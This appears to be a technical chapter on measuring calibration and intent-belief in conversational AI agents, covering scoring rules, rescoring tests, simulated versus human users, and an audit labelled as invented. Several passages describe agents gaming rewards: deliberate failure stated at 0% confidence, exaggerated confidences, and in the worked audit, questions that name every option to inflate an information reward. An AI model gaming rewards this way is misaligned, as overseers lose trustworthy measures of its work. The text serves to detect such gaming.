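Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, so opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose an agent gives its top intent 80% in every conversation. In half of them the user gave a clear answer, and the agent is always right. In the other half the reply was empty, and the agent is right 60% of the time. The calibration error is zero, although the agent is 20 points too confident after every empty reply. The log score for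 the top intent alone is worse for this agent, averaging −0.50, than for one that reports honest confidences of 100% and 60%, which averages −0.34.

An uninformative forecast can also be perfectly calibrated. In *Knowing the Store* (2026), which tests whether agents know what their memory contains, the memory covered only 5.95% of the hard questions. Forecasting 5.95% for every one of them gave a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.056. The model's own recalibrated forecasts were barely better, with a Brier score of 0.052.

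Ranking measures have a different weakness because they depend only on the order of the confidences. The most common one, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. If training raises confidences of 50%, 60% and 70% to 97%, 98% and 99%, AUROC stays the same.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a measure without either weakness, the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS). At each step t the agent states a probability F(t) that the task will eventually succeed. With Y = 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is

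TPS = Σ w(t) S(F(t), Y)

where S is a strictly proper score and the weights w(t) are positive and fixed in advance. By default they favor early steps, so a three-step conversation has weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The honest report at step t is

q(t) = P(Y = 1 | everything seen up to step t)

This is the share of runs that would succeed if the same agent were rerun many times from that point. Each term in the sum is best when F(t) = q(t), so only honesty at every step gives the best expected total.

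Scoring the average of the confidences does not have this property. Suppose the honest probability is 50% at the first step and then moves to 70% or 30%. The honest averages are 60% and 40%. An agent that exaggerates its second confidence to 90% or 10% gets averages of 70% and 30%, which match the true chances at that point and improve its expected Brier score by 0.01.

Raghu and colleagues tested the measures on 201 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, in which a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model succeeded 44% of the time. Its stated confidence was nearly always 90%, 95% or 100%. Recalibration on other conversations turned these values into 33%, 34% and 47%.

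| Forecast | AUROC (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | TPS, log score (higher is better) | TPS, Brier version (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.62 | 0.54 | −6.35 | −0.54 |
| After recalibration | 0.61 | 0.08 | −0.68 | −0.24 |
| Always the average success rate | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.69 | −0.25 |

Recalibration removed the overconfidence and raised TPS by 5.67 nats, but it hardly changed AUROC. Calibration error reflected the overconfidence, but it ranks the constant forecast first. TPS shows that the recalibrated confidence was only slightly more informative than the constant. The size of the change in the log version of TPS depends on the probability floor. With the floor used here, one in a million, the penalty for a stated 100% followed by failure was 13.8 nats. With a 1% floor, it would be 4.6 nats.

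TPS takes the agent's behavior as given, so an agent that always fails on purpose and states a 0% chance of success gets a perfect score. The designer therefore has to read TPS alongside task success.

For a belief about intent, the same proof works with the log score of the whole belief against the saved intent at each turn. This version also makes unfinished conversations easier to handle, because the saved intent gives every conversation a label, finished or not. On WebShop, a simulated online store, 145 of 308 usable runs hit the step limit before it was clear whether the agent had succeeded. These runs were three times as long as the finished ones, so leaving them out would probably remove many of the harder tasks. Raghu and colleagues had to count them as failures, which moved the score from −0.82 to −0.66 without any change in the agent.

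*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends the log and Brier scores for checking beliefs, but it also lists the fall in entropy, on which a collapsed agent does very well. The fall in entropy can therefore be used to describe a belief but not to validate it.

The designer should test calibration separately at each turn, as *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) does, and should also separate informative replies from empty ones. With 200 conversations where confidence is near 80%, the standard error is about 3 points, so a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy is unlikely to be chance.

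### Rescoring the same conversations

The belief gap can have several causes. If the policy is more confident than the frozen estimator but has a worse log score, the policy's belief has probably collapsed. If the estimator is more confident and scores worse, the policy has probably learned to make it overconfident. If the policy scores better than the estimator, it may have become better at interpreting the evidence, in which case the estimator needs refreshing.

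It helps to include some tasks with a known ideal belief. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the distance from the truth as −ln b(i), where b(i) is the probability assigned to the true state i, and compare an agent's update with the one given by Bayes' rule. In a number-guessing game with 20 equally likely candidates left, the ideal distance is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Running such games through both the policy and the estimator shows which of them updates incorrectly on the evidence. On one task, Zou and colleagues found that two Qwen2.5 models tended to make larger update errors as their beliefs moved further from the truth, so a designer should look at the worst conversations as well as the average gap.

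Rescoring with a model from another family is better at detecting gaming than at ruling it out. If gains have risen by 0.9 nats under the training estimator but only 0.2 under the other model, most of the improvement depends on the training estimator. Similar increases under both models are weaker evidence that the improvement is real, because persuasive wording sometimes transfers between families, as it did in the mathematics experiment with a second judge.

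Deng and colleagues assume that only the answer to a question can change the goal's probability. Scoring each question before its reply tests this assumption. If it holds, the question alone should change the log score by about zero on average across held-out users. A positive average can come from questions that name likely goals or from what Li and colleagues call self-completion, in which the model answers its own question.

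Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, provide a design for the test with empty answers. They built guessing games about objects and cities in which each turn adds a useful clue. They then replaced the latest clue with a placebo, such as "Is this a valid hint?" answered by "Yes", and compared the model's confidence before the turn, after the real clue and after the placebo. Of the methods they tried, asking the model whether the clues left only one possible answer best separated real clues from placebos.

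Their results also show why the earlier checkpoint is needed for comparison. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model not trained on an uncertainty reward was correct about 19% of the time in the city game, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 66 points.

Shuffled answers need more care than empty ones. A reply taken from an unrelated conversation contains no information about the flight, so the belief should not sharpen. If the designer instead swaps in another traveler's reply to the same question, the belief should sharpen toward that other traveler's intent. If it still moves toward the original traveler's intent, information must be leaking from somewhere else, such as the style of the intent list.

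### Failures on purpose and successes by luck

To look for deliberate failure, the designer reads the final actions with the lowest stated confidence. An honest agent with a 20% chance of being right still makes its best guess. Bookings to a city nobody mentioned, empty actions and malformed output are signs that the agent has given up. The experiments with gameable rewards showed that accuracy can fall most where information is missing, so the designer counts requests with vague replies separately.

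Empty actions have to stay in the totals. If an agent succeeds in 56 of 70 attempts and returns nothing in 30 other conversations, its success rate is 56%, not 80%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a set of four-choice questions, scores each refusal or unreadable answer as a random choice made with 25% confidence. Excluding them would favor models that refuse the hard questions.

Success alone doesn't show that the agent understood the request. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, reviewed 78 successful runs on ambiguous requests. In 69 of them, the agent chose the right item while the request could still be read in at least two ways, and it had received a clarifying reply first in only three.

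A designer also can't judge whether questions help by comparing an agent's conversations that contain questions with those that don't. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents asked more often on harder tasks, which makes questions look harmful. Some questions do cause harm. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four runs failed because the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026 and the website had data only for 2024. The original request succeeded without a question.

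The cleaner comparison stops each agent after a fixed number of questions and makes it act. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* did this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to recover missing details of an image. With one question allowed per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details and the untrained model 27.7%. The gain came from asking questions rather than from better guessing, because with no questions allowed the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained model 14.8%.

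But the same number of questions can take a user more effort if the questions are longer. The trained model's questions in that experiment were 22 to 37 words longer, so a designer should count words too. The designer should also separately measure how well the model decides when to ask, since Huang and colleagues found that methods with similar asking rates on vague requests differed in how well they distinguished vague requests from clear ones.

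Better beliefs don't guarantee better actions either. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), two versions of an agent both improved on every measure of belief about whether a retail task was feasible, but one solved 28% of the feasible tasks and the other 59%.

### From simulated users to people

Changing the simulator is the easier half of the last test. One option is to answer the agent's questions from a fixed script based on human-written intents, as in *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents. Leading questions can't change the intents behind a fixed script. If a language model plays the user, the designer should also compare the options users accept with their saved intents. If A was the saved intent of half the users but 90% end up with it, the agent is steering them toward A.

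Results can depend on the simulator. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks of τ-bench and changed only the simulated user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer on 18 tasks, three from each of six levels of simulated success between 0% and 100%. Simulated success on these tasks averages 50% by construction, and the agent reached 45.2% with US participants. The averages are close because errors in both directions partly cancel. With human customers, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks with 0% simulated success and 39% of the time on tasks with 60%. Part of this mismatch is probably noise, since each task's simulated success rate came from only five runs, and a task can fail five times in a row by chance.

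Success was also higher for White speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the gap was 19 points among participants over 55. An average over all users would hide that an agent understands some of them much less well.

In the larger comparison by Zhou and colleagues, an agent based on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. One likely reason is that people volunteer less information. Short messages made up 29% of what they sent, compared with 1% for GPT-4o as a simulated user. A persona prompt meant to make one simulator more human lowered its overall score for resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6.

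People also often disagreed with the automatic check of success. They judged 71% of the conversations that failed it to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Participants playing a role may not notice a wrong database entry, so neither judgment is clearly right, and a designer should report both. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then checking whether the ranking of agents holds.

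Even a smaller set needs about 370 independent conversations per agent to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in success rates when success is around 60%.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* reports the best test of a trained questioner with real users. In a preregistered study, 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, the participant saw a target image, wrote a request for it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Half of the rounds used the trained model and half used the untrained one.

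| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity of the description to the target | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image to the target | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained model did better both before and after adjusting for the number of questions. The adjusted result needs some caution because participants decided when to stop, and the quality of the questions probably affected that decision. The model had no significant advantage after zero or one answer, which again suggests that the benefit came from the exchange. Participants could see the target throughout, so the study can't show whether the model would steer someone who was still undecided.

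Some gains have been shown only in simulation so far. In *Asking What Matters*, an 8-billion-parameter questioner for software tasks matched GPT-5's success rate with 41% fewer questions, but its rewards were based on what simulated users could answer.

### A worked audit with invented numbers

Suppose a designer trains the flight agent with a reward for information: the rise in the log-likelihood that a frozen estimator gives to a written description of the true intent. The initial belief is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with an expected log score of −1.03. Between steps 200 and 1,000 the reward more than doubles, but held-out log score and task success don't improve. **Every number in this table is invented for illustration.**

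| Measurement (invented) | Step 200 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Information reward per conversation, in nats | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Log score of the policy's final belief, held-out users | −0.48 | −0.49 |
| Task success, held-out users | 74% | 73% |
| Log score of the policy's final belief, training users | −0.47 | −0.48 |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Rise in the policy's top probability after an empty reply | 0.01 | 0.01 |
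| Empty or invalid bookings | 1% | 1% |
| Information reward under a second model family | 0.53 | 1.40 |
| Part of the reward already present before the reply | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Reward when the three intents' probabilities must sum to one | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The log score on training users stayed flat, and memorizing the training requests would have raised it. The policy's belief hasn't collapsed, since its confidence still matches its accuracy and an empty reply barely changes its belief. The share of empty and invalid bookings is steady, so the agent isn't failing on purpose.

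The second model family gives nearly the same reward, which rules out a quirk of one estimator. Either the conversations carry more information or both models share a weakness. A shared weakness is more likely, because more information should have improved the log score and it did not improve.

The designer scores the questions without their answers to find where the gain comes from. Of the 1.45 nats, 0.90 appear before the user replies, so the simulator's replies can't be the source of that part. The designer reads the questions with the largest early gains and finds that many now say, "Flights can be cheap, fast or refundable. Is there anything else?" The user answers, "No, that's all." Naming the three options makes the text of all three descriptions more likely, including the true one.

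The last row confirms the cause. When the three probabilities must sum to one, a rise common to all of them cancels, and the reward falls to 0.54 nats, which equals the actual improvement in the log score, from −1.03 to −0.49.

The designer can switch to this normalized reward and restart training from step 200, before the policy learned the habit. The designer then has to rerun all the tests, because the new reward can have a different weakness.
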